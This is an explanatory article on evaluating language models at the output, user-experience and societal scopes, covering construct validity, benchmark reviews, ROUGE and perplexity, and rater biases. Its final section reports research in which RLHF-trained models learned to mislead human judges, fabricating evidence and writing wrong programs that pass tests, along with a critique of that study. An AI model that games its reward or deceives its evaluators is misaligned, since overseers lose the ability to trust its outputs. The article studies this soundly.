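# Evaluating language models by their outputs, their users' experience and their effects on society: methods and common errors

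## What is measured at each of the three scopes

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Evaluating one means measuring its performance or effects and judging the result against some standard. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned evaluation as picking a target such as bias, turning it into something observable, measuring it, and deciding whether the result is good enough. Deciding what to test and what counts as good requires value judgements. Evaluation also includes less structured work, such as probing a system with no fixed question in mind.

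An *output evaluation* measures the text or actions that a model produces, without observing what happens to users. An *experience evaluation* measures what people who use a model report, do, learn or decide. A *societal evaluation* measures a group, market, institution or population in which models are in use, including people who have never used one.

### False health information at each scope

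Health advice illustrates the difference between the scopes because a single bad answer can matter at all three. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an article in eClinicalMedicine, describes a test of four chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and others recommended that infants drink water. At the output scope, a clinician can judge whether such an answer is wrong by checking the transcript against a medical guideline, even if no patient ever received it.

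Most medical testing of chatbots involves scoring their answers to a set of questions. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, two investigators independently scored five chatbots' answers to 15 expert-validated questions for accuracy and completeness. Draelos and colleagues used questions in which patients sought medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos's team found 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, and that unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Newer models have since replaced the ones the team tested, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that each is a percentage of answers.

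A wrong answer harms its reader only if the reader believes it and acts on it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated medical answers from doctors and from an AI system, and could not tell which were which. They judged the AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. Even the low-accuracy AI answers were rated slightly higher than the doctors' on average, though that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers already knew which answers were inaccurate and were testing whether readers would notice, so this is a finding about people. Trust ratings don't show what people do with the advice, such as whether they skip an appointment, so that would have to be measured separately.

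Both studies asked people to rate answers, so they are easy to confuse. The preventive-medicine study used investigators' ratings to measure the chatbots, whereas in the trust study the ratings were themselves the result. Hiring people to score answers does not change what an output evaluation measures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes people as "external judges" from people as "embedded actors", and notes that most evaluations with human participants use them as judges.

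If many readers believe such answers, vaccination rates might fall, false claims might accumulate on widely used websites, or patients might stop trusting their doctors. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, a figure that *The risks of AI-generated health advice* repeats. This figure measures exposure but doesn't establish any of these effects. Multiplying it by an unsafe-answer rate would not give the number of people harmed, because the test questions may not resemble the ones people ask and nobody has counted how many readers followed the advice.

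At this scope, Weidinger and colleagues, who use misinformation as a case study, propose measuring shifts in public trust across a whole population and the prevalence of false synthetic content in public sources. As a precedent from outside health, they cite Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. A health study could compare public beliefs about vaccines in the same way, but evaluators would have only forecasts until enough people had used the system for long enough.

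### Where the division comes from

Weidinger and colleagues name three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They took the idea from system safety, a branch of engineering. An older approach to safety tested each component of a machine separately and judged the whole machine by the combined results. That approach suits tightly constrained industrial processes but fails where software and people interact with a lot of freedom. Whether a model's capability leads to harm depends on who uses it, for what, and in which institutions, so each layer adds more of that context. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence.

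The borders between the scopes are also blurred. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) describes the distinction between its layers as a matter of degree. For example, adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, normally measures what the model will produce. It measures human interaction if the evaluator instead records how much effort the tester needed.

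A few months earlier, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, had divided the field in two. One half covers a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it. Its seven categories are bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. The other half covers people and society, with five categories:

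- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalization and violence
- concentration of authority
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

This scheme has no separate place for the individual user, and some of its base-system categories have nothing to do with outputs. The carbon emissions from training a model, for example, fall outside all three scopes, which start from what the model does in use.

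*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University, presents the most recent of these frameworks, which sorts evaluations into model, human and societal levels. The labels nearly match the scopes of output, experience and society, but the contents differ. Ziems and colleagues define human-level evaluation as concerning how people experience a model rather than what it produces, yet they include stereotype benchmarks in it (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). Two of these, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, present pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and score a model on which version it treats as more probable. AdvBench, a safety benchmark at the same level, tests whether hostile prompts draw harmful text out of a model. None of these benchmarks involves users.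 Ziems and colleagues also place TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that checks for common misconceptions, at the human level, whereas Weidinger and colleagues place it in the capability layer. Solaiman and colleagues place bias and stereotypes in the base system.

A similar mismatch occurs one level higher. Ziems and colleagues discuss RealHumanEval under societal evaluation, although it records how many coding tasks individual programmers complete with an AI tool and how quickly. They also include a trial in which only some tutors had an AI assistant. This trial is harder to classify because the researchers also looked at the students, who did not use the assistant, so part of the result is a spillover onto non-users. Weidinger and colleagues similarly list experiments on the productivity of individual writers and programmers as pilot studies of economic impact.

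Filing evaluations this way sorts them by what is at stake, which is nearly always people and eventually society. The reason for doing so is sensible, since stereotypes hurt people and a developer who runs StereoSet presumably does so for their sake. But public health was at stake in every one of the medical studies, whether the researchers measured answers or readers, so all of them would get the same label, and it would not show what each study had observed.

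Sorting evaluations by what they measure makes clear what still has to be inferred. A stereotype score is evidence about outputs, and drawing conclusions about effects on people takes further argument and evidence. The same rule places *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) among evaluations of outputs, since it scores model behaviour despite having human impact in its title. The drawback is that a test for racist language and a spelling test fall into the same class, so someone deciding which harms deserve attention first will also want the other sorting.

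### How many evaluations reach people

Alongside the framework of Weidinger and colleagues, Weidinger and Isaac reported in October 2023 that 85.6% of safety evaluations of generative AI addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The research group and its reviewers gathered every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included sets of inputs with a metric and applications of a method such as a user study, provided someone had published results from applying them to a generative AI system. The group then coded each evaluation by type of output, area of risk and layer. Evaluations of image and audio systems were eligible, but three quarters of those included targeted text.

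So the shares describe published safety evaluations that one group of experts knew about. A benchmark that every developer runs counts the same as a study that one team ran once. The share for human interaction may also be too low, because companies test products on users but, as Weidinger and colleagues note, seldom publish the results.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the exercise more systematically. They searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations, read developers' technical documentation, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They collected more than 200 evaluations, all published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and found that these also concentrated on models in isolation.

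Those figures are from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a newer count by layer. The closest is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources. It graded each for detail from 0 to 3, and developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluators. However, it covered only the seven base-system categories of Solaiman and colleagues and left out evaluations of people and society, so its data cannot show whether the 2023 shares have changed. In March 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* still described measurements of what users can do with a model's help as rare in safety work. That is some evidence that the gap persists, although it comes from a paper that proposes a method for filling it.

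### Terms for judging a measurement

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as trust or prejudice, and evaluators of language models have borrowed their vocabulary. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is this kind of measurement problem.

A *construct* is a quality one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as the safety of medical advice. A *proxy* is an observable quantity measured in its place, such as the share of answers that agree with a clinical guideline. Of the 31 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 14 judged correctness by agreement with guidelines and ignored the clinical context. Agreement is easy to score, but advice can match the guideline and still be wrong for a particular patient.

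*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed. A chatbot may answer the same question differently at different times. Most of the infectious-disease studies put each question to the model only once, so they could not have detected such variation. Human scorers vary too, so the preventive-medicine study used two and checked their agreement.

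*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is named after. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a test for harmful stereotypes that scored associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model could link those two words on every run, which would make the score perfectly reliable without measuring harm.

*Ecological validity* is how closely test conditions resemble real use. Of the 31 infectious-disease studies, 21 used invented or curated cases, without the ambiguity and missing records of an actual clinic. Length of use also matters. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that single-prompt tests miss harms that develop over extended interaction.

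The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the model, or with a different one. A person who takes bad advice from a chatbot might have found the same advice through a search engine, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. Nobody can observe what happens to the same person both with and without the chatbot.

A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by assigning people or tasks to conditions by chance. If a coin toss assigns each of 1,000 volunteers to either a chatbot or a search engine, the two groups will be similar on average in age, health and scepticism, and a sufficiently large difference in what they later decide is due to the tool. This method is much harder to apply to a whole society. An evaluator who wants to know whether chatbots changed a country's trust in its doctors has no identical country without chatbots, and has to use other places or earlier years for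 comparison.

The table compares the three scopes. The times are rough.

| | Output evaluation | Experience evaluation | Societal evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit measured | A text or action that the model produces | A person who uses the model | A group, market, institution or population, including non-users |
| Usual method | Benchmark, expert scoring, adversarial testing | Randomised trial, user study, survey, usage records | Population survey, economic or health statistics, staged release |
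| Comparison | A reference answer or another model's output | Similar people without the model, or with another tool | Other places or earlier periods |
| Time needed | Hours to weeks | One session to several months | Months to years |
| Main threat to validity | The proxy misses the construct | Participants or tasks differ from real use | Something else caused the change |

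## Stating the claim before choosing a measure

An evaluator needs a claim to test before looking for a measure. "This assistant helps people with health questions" is too loose, because a developer could defend it with accurate answers, satisfied users or shorter queues at clinics, whichever turned out well. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, recommends checking what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Evaluators can settle the same points in advance.

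### From a claim to a measure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the construct and define it, including what the definition leaves out.
3. Say whom the claim is about and what the comparison is.
4. Choose a proxy and write down why it should track the construct.
5. Write down which result would count against the claim.

Evaluators often don't define what they are measuring. Wallach and colleagues distinguish the loose meanings people attach to a word from an explicit definition of it, and recommend settling the definition before building an instrument such as a benchmark. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of asking crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not. If nobody has defined stereotyping, each worker has to use their own definition,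 and the resulting percentage mixes those definitions together.

The same paper offers a template that states the quantity to measure as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For a health assistant, that could be the share of unsafe advice in its answers to all the health questions that British adults ask it in a year. Filling in the template shows that a test set is only a sample of that population. The template doesn't include a comparison, so the evaluator has to add one.

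An evaluator has to specify what result would refute the claim before seeing the data, because someone with many outcomes to choose from will usually find one that improved. If an assistant has no effect and the evaluator tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### One claim split into three

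The claim about health questions contains at least three claims, one at each scope.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers to adults' health questions are at least as safe as those of nurses on a telephone advice line | Share of answers that clinicians judge unsafe, without knowing who wrote them | Nurses' answers to the same questions | The assistant gives a larger share of unsafe answers |
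| Adults choose the right level of care more often with the assistant than with their usual sources | Share of participants who pick the option (home, clinic or emergency department) that a panel of doctors chose | A randomly assigned group using whatever they normally would | The assistant group does no better, in a trial large enough to detect a five-point gain |
| Offering the assistant across a region cuts clinic visits for minor complaints without delaying urgent care | Such visits per 1,000 residents, and the share of appendicitis patients who arrive with a ruptured appendix | Similar regions that receive the assistant a year later | Visits fall no faster than in the other regions, or more patients arrive late |

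Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An assistant may answer well-phrased questions correctly and still fail people who leave out an important symptom, which is why a trial at the University of Oxford observed members of the public using chatbots. Better decisions could also increase the burden on clinics if the assistant correctly sends in people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

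The regional claim needs separate measures of the population's health and the number of clinic visits, because visits would also fall if the assistant wrongly reassured people who were ill.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many published benchmarks lack parts of this groundwork. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a language-model benchmark. The search began with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024, drawn from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. A reviewer then coded each paper on what it set out to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims.

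Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because benchmarks are often small. If a model gets 80% of 250 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so another model that scores 82% may be no better.

Reviewers judged that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured. That figure is unreliable, because two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 papers agreed on whether a paper gave a definition only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement averaged 68% across all the coding questions. About half of the definitions that reviewers found were of terms whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness".

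Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some took their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model solves problems with larger numbers.

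The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since 2024. The underlying complaint, that evaluation goals are unclear, is much older than today's chatbots. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a survey of 257 papers, traces it back to 1981.

### Testing whether a measure fits its construct

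Suppose an evaluator has written 500 questions to measure the safety of health advice. There are four main ways to check whether the score deserves that name:

- Coverage: the questions should include every important part of the construct. A set with nothing on pregnancy or drug interactions would fail.
- Agreement: models that score well should also do well on other measures of safe advice, such as clinicians' reviews of real conversations. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
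- Independence: scores should track measures of other things, such as general knowledge, less closely. This is discriminant validity.
- Prediction: scores should forecast an outcome outside the test, such as how often patients who use each model choose the right level of care.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked agreement and independence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

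Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often correlated weakly or negatively with each other. Among capability benchmarks, those labelled "reasoning" correlated about as strongly with those labelled "knowledge" as with each other, so the two groups may not measure different abilities.

The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

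Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When two multiple-choice tests agree, their shared format may therefore be the reason.

Low agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since safety may consist of several unrelated qualities. High agreement is hard to interpret as well, because a generally stronger model tends to do better on everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with this second difficulty by borrowing factor analysis from psychology. The basic equation is

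*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, *L* records how much each capability contributes to each score, and *e* is error peculiar to each benchmark. Kearns made two changes. Capabilities could depend on the logarithm of the model's size, and scores rose along an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing towards 100%.

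The data covered 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the basic version, a single factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and it seemed largely to reflect model size. In the new version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the change to separating size from capability, but a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

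Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one set of tasks at a time, fitting the method to the lowest 80% of scores on that set, and forecasting the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method. The new method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637). The withheld tasks came from the same multiple-choice benchmark as the others, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the capabilities predict anything outside it.

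### Questions without a correct answer

All of these checks are easier when someone can mark the answers, but many people ask assistants for judgements that have no answer key, such as whether a policy is worth its cost. Economists face the same difficulty when they survey people about what they would pay for cleaner rivers, which have no market price, so they check whether the answers respond sensibly to changes in the question.

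Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey of this kind. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for an improvement in water quality that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. Support should fall as the tax rises. Under a scope test, a policy should also be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions for some of the tests before collecting the data, so they could not adjust those predictions afterwards.

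Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test because it voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, support at that price fell to 0% and 8%, respectively. The models also differed on the scope test when the larger policy covered a whole region and the smaller one covered only the household's own watershed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons, while the two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored.

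The newest models passed, which showed that they were consistent, but they could still be wrong. At the same income, they valued the improvements at about four and six times the average in the human survey. A failure can also have a simple explanation. Alexander and Kling never swapped the order of "yes" and "no", so a tendency to choose one option could explain some of the flat responses.

The same approach works for health advice. Doctors may disagree about how soon a patient with a headache should seek help, but the advice should not become less urgent when the patient also reports a fever and a stiff neck. An evaluator can test this without deciding how urgent the advice should be in either case.

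### Whether validation takes too long

Developers may object that models change faster than anyone can validate a test. The public leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its organisers considered its benchmarks obsolete. Studies with people take even longer, and *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) points out that not every researcher has the time, money or training to run them.

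Validation mostly concerns the test, which can stay in use after the models are replaced. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on models released before and after October 2024, and their findings held in both groups. Their study took about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but they released the data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run the benchmark on some of the same models and check its correlations with much less computing.

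In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra problems, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning in general. A developer in a hurry can therefore describe a set of questions, report the model's accuracy on them and claim nothing more. Writing down the claim and the result that would refute it takes only hours, so a tight schedule is a poor reason to skip that step.

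The objection is stronger for claims about users and populations. A developer who claims that an assistant reduces clinic visits has to observe clinic visits, and may have replaced the model before a year of records is complete. The result then applies only to the version studied. Evaluators need a separate argument to extend it to the new version, and they can partly check that argument by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their advice.

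## Scoring model outputs: why surface cues pass for quality

Most ways of scoring a model's open-ended text respond partly to *surface cues*, which are features of presentation, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, that can change without affecting the substance. Counting words or noticing a tidy list takes seconds, but a doctor may need several minutes to check a paragraph of medical advice.

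### How a cue comes to stand for quality

Surface cues get into scores because they often accompany quality. People who know a subject tend to write more about it, organise it better and hedge less. In a collection of answers by people, length may therefore predict quality fairly well, and a score that depends on length will pass a validation check against those answers. The prediction fails once length can change without knowledge changing, for instance when a developer instructs a model to write more. It also weakens when a company keeps whichever version of a model scores highest, or trains the model on the score directly, because padding and other easy ways to raise the score then become more common.

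In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced this process in data for training reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep the rest the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On these pairs, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The reward model had apparently learned cues that accompanied preferred answers in its training data, and it still relied on them where people did not.

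The rewriting changed some content as well as form. In one sample pair, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol.

Sometimes a cue predicts the opposite of what readers assume. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a Mistral model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones, and that length alone often detected errors as well as more elaborate methods. A language model had labelled the answers right or wrong, so part of the pattern could come from the effect of length on its labels.

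### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

For years, researchers scored generated text by comparing it with a reference text, usually one that a person had written. The two best-known metrics are BLEU (2002), for translations, and ROUGE (2004), for summaries. Both count shared *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU uses precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and subtracts something for outputs that are too short. ROUGE originally emphasised recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Researchers now usually report its F1 score, which combines the two:

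F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 applies this formula to single words. Suppose the reference answer to a parent's question is "The drug is not safe for children".

| Model's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for children | 6 | 6/6 | 6/7 | 0.92 |
| Do not give this medicine to children | 2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0.29 |

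The dangerous answer scores three times as high as the sound one because it matches the reference except for the missing word "not", and ROUGE-1 gives "not" the same weight as "the". The gap is wider under ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of consecutive words. The dangerous answer scores 0.73, while the sound answer scores 0 because it shares no pairs with the reference. More references would help, but nobody can list every acceptable way to phrase a warning.

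These metrics work best where acceptable outputs resemble each other. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of two decades of criticism, cites a review by Reiter that found BLEU useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for other kinds of text or for single sentences. Acceptable summaries vary more. When Kryscinski and colleagues had five people rate summaries of 100 news articles, ROUGE did not correlate significantly with the ratings for relevance or faithfulness to the article. Sun and colleagues showed that, up to a certain length, a system could raise its ROUGE score just by writing longer summaries, even if they were worse. Still, every paper that introduced a summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric.

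### Embedding metrics and perplexity

Embedding metrics were meant to recognize paraphrases. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word in its context, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. BERTScore, a common metric of this type, pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities, so "medicine" can earn credit for matching "drug".

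Kaster and colleagues found that several embedding metrics still depended heavily on shared words. When they tested sentences that used nearly the same words as the reference but meant something else, the metrics gave misleading scores. Ziems and colleagues describe the same fault in translation, where BERTScore may rank a wrong translation with familiar wording above a correct one with different wording. On news summaries, Bhandari and colleagues found that none of the embedding metrics they tested tracked human judgement of individual summaries better than ROUGE.

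*Perplexity* needs no reference answer to compare against. It measures how improbable a text is according to a model that predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. In the standard definition, which *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to test whether a model assigns higher probability to an original scientific abstract or an altered one, the perplexity of a text of *t* tokens is

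PP = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. Fluent, conventional text gets a low perplexity whether or not it is true. Ziems and colleagues also note that optimising for perplexity alone can make a model's responses monotonous.

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a single crucial error in a long text hardly changes it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong version of this for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If such a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with near-certainty, it must copy other long strings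 wrongly even though their perplexity is almost as low as possible. For example, a model that has become very confident about long runs of zeros may fail on a run of zeros that ends in a one. The researchers saw this pattern in a small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each always assigns the same probability *c* to the answer it chooses. If a model is right in a share *a* of cases, then

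ln PP = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.53. One that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a perplexity of 1.84. Lower perplexity is better, so the less accurate model ranks first. Someone who needs reliable probabilities might agree with that ranking, because overconfidence is a fault, but a user who sees only the answers would be better off with the more accurate model.

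### People who read outputs

Researchers often treat human ratings as the standard because no automatic metric can reliably determine whether an answer is good. But raters who work quickly also rely on surface cues. A single overall rating makes this hard to notice because an output that is worse in one respect can still get the higher rating by being better in another, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out from experience with machine translation.

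Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how different errors affect people's overall ratings of model outputs. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and a different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and by much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the user's request did.

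They also checked whether raters could judge one quality at a time, by pairing some answers with questions they had not been written for. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but did not change whether their facts were true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the question. Raters still reported more factual errors in these answers. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

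In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers assessed 1,500 of the resulting outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. Overall quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. The comparison with the researchers' error counts shows a bias, which the correlation alone would not, since good answers may deserve a confident tone. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts are not an unbiased standard either.

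Length also affects how likely people think an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In some conditions, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations and more confident wording both raised people's estimates. The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reached 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text raised people's confidence in the answers but didn't help them tell which were right.

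Those experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. More recent work suggests that the problem has outlasted them, although several of the studies are small:

- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.
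- In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advice from a language model was about four times as long as advice from people, and participants judged the model's advice more persuasive and reliable. Being right gave the clearest advantage to the human advisers. The messages differed in more than length, so length may not be the reason.
- Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge answers to reasoning questions, some with a planted wrong conclusion. The participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

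The last result would mean that length can help or hinder a reader, depending on the amount. But the three length groups had only seven wrong answers in total, so one or two unusually easy questions could have produced the peak in the middle.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, the largest of the recent studies, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training, then showed them a model's analysis and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in an average of 2.81% of cases a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues attribute these changes partly to the model's wording, because the most common pattern in participants' explanations of their revisions was deference to the analysis as an expert source. The experiment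 can't separate wording from content, because no group read the same information in plainer language. Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when the model was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%), which suggests that false content caused some of the errors.

Careful experts judge quality better than quick raters, but they take more time and money. Gehrmann and colleagues describe how quick overall ratings often placed human translations below machine ones, while experts who marked individual errors placed them above. In another project they cite, a detailed accuracy check of each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

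### Training a model on approval

Raters' mistakes matter more once developers train models on the raters' judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Early failures of training on a proxy were easy to spot, as when Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE in 2017 and it produced barely readable text. Failures are harder to spot when the model gets better at convincing its raters.

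Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general user preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing each program's two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

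| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely improved. The trained story model fabricated evidence that readers found more convincing, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

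In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training behind these widely known figures. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models received none of the story. The language model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise one, so training could improve little except how persuasively the model argued.

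Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to roughly chance. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

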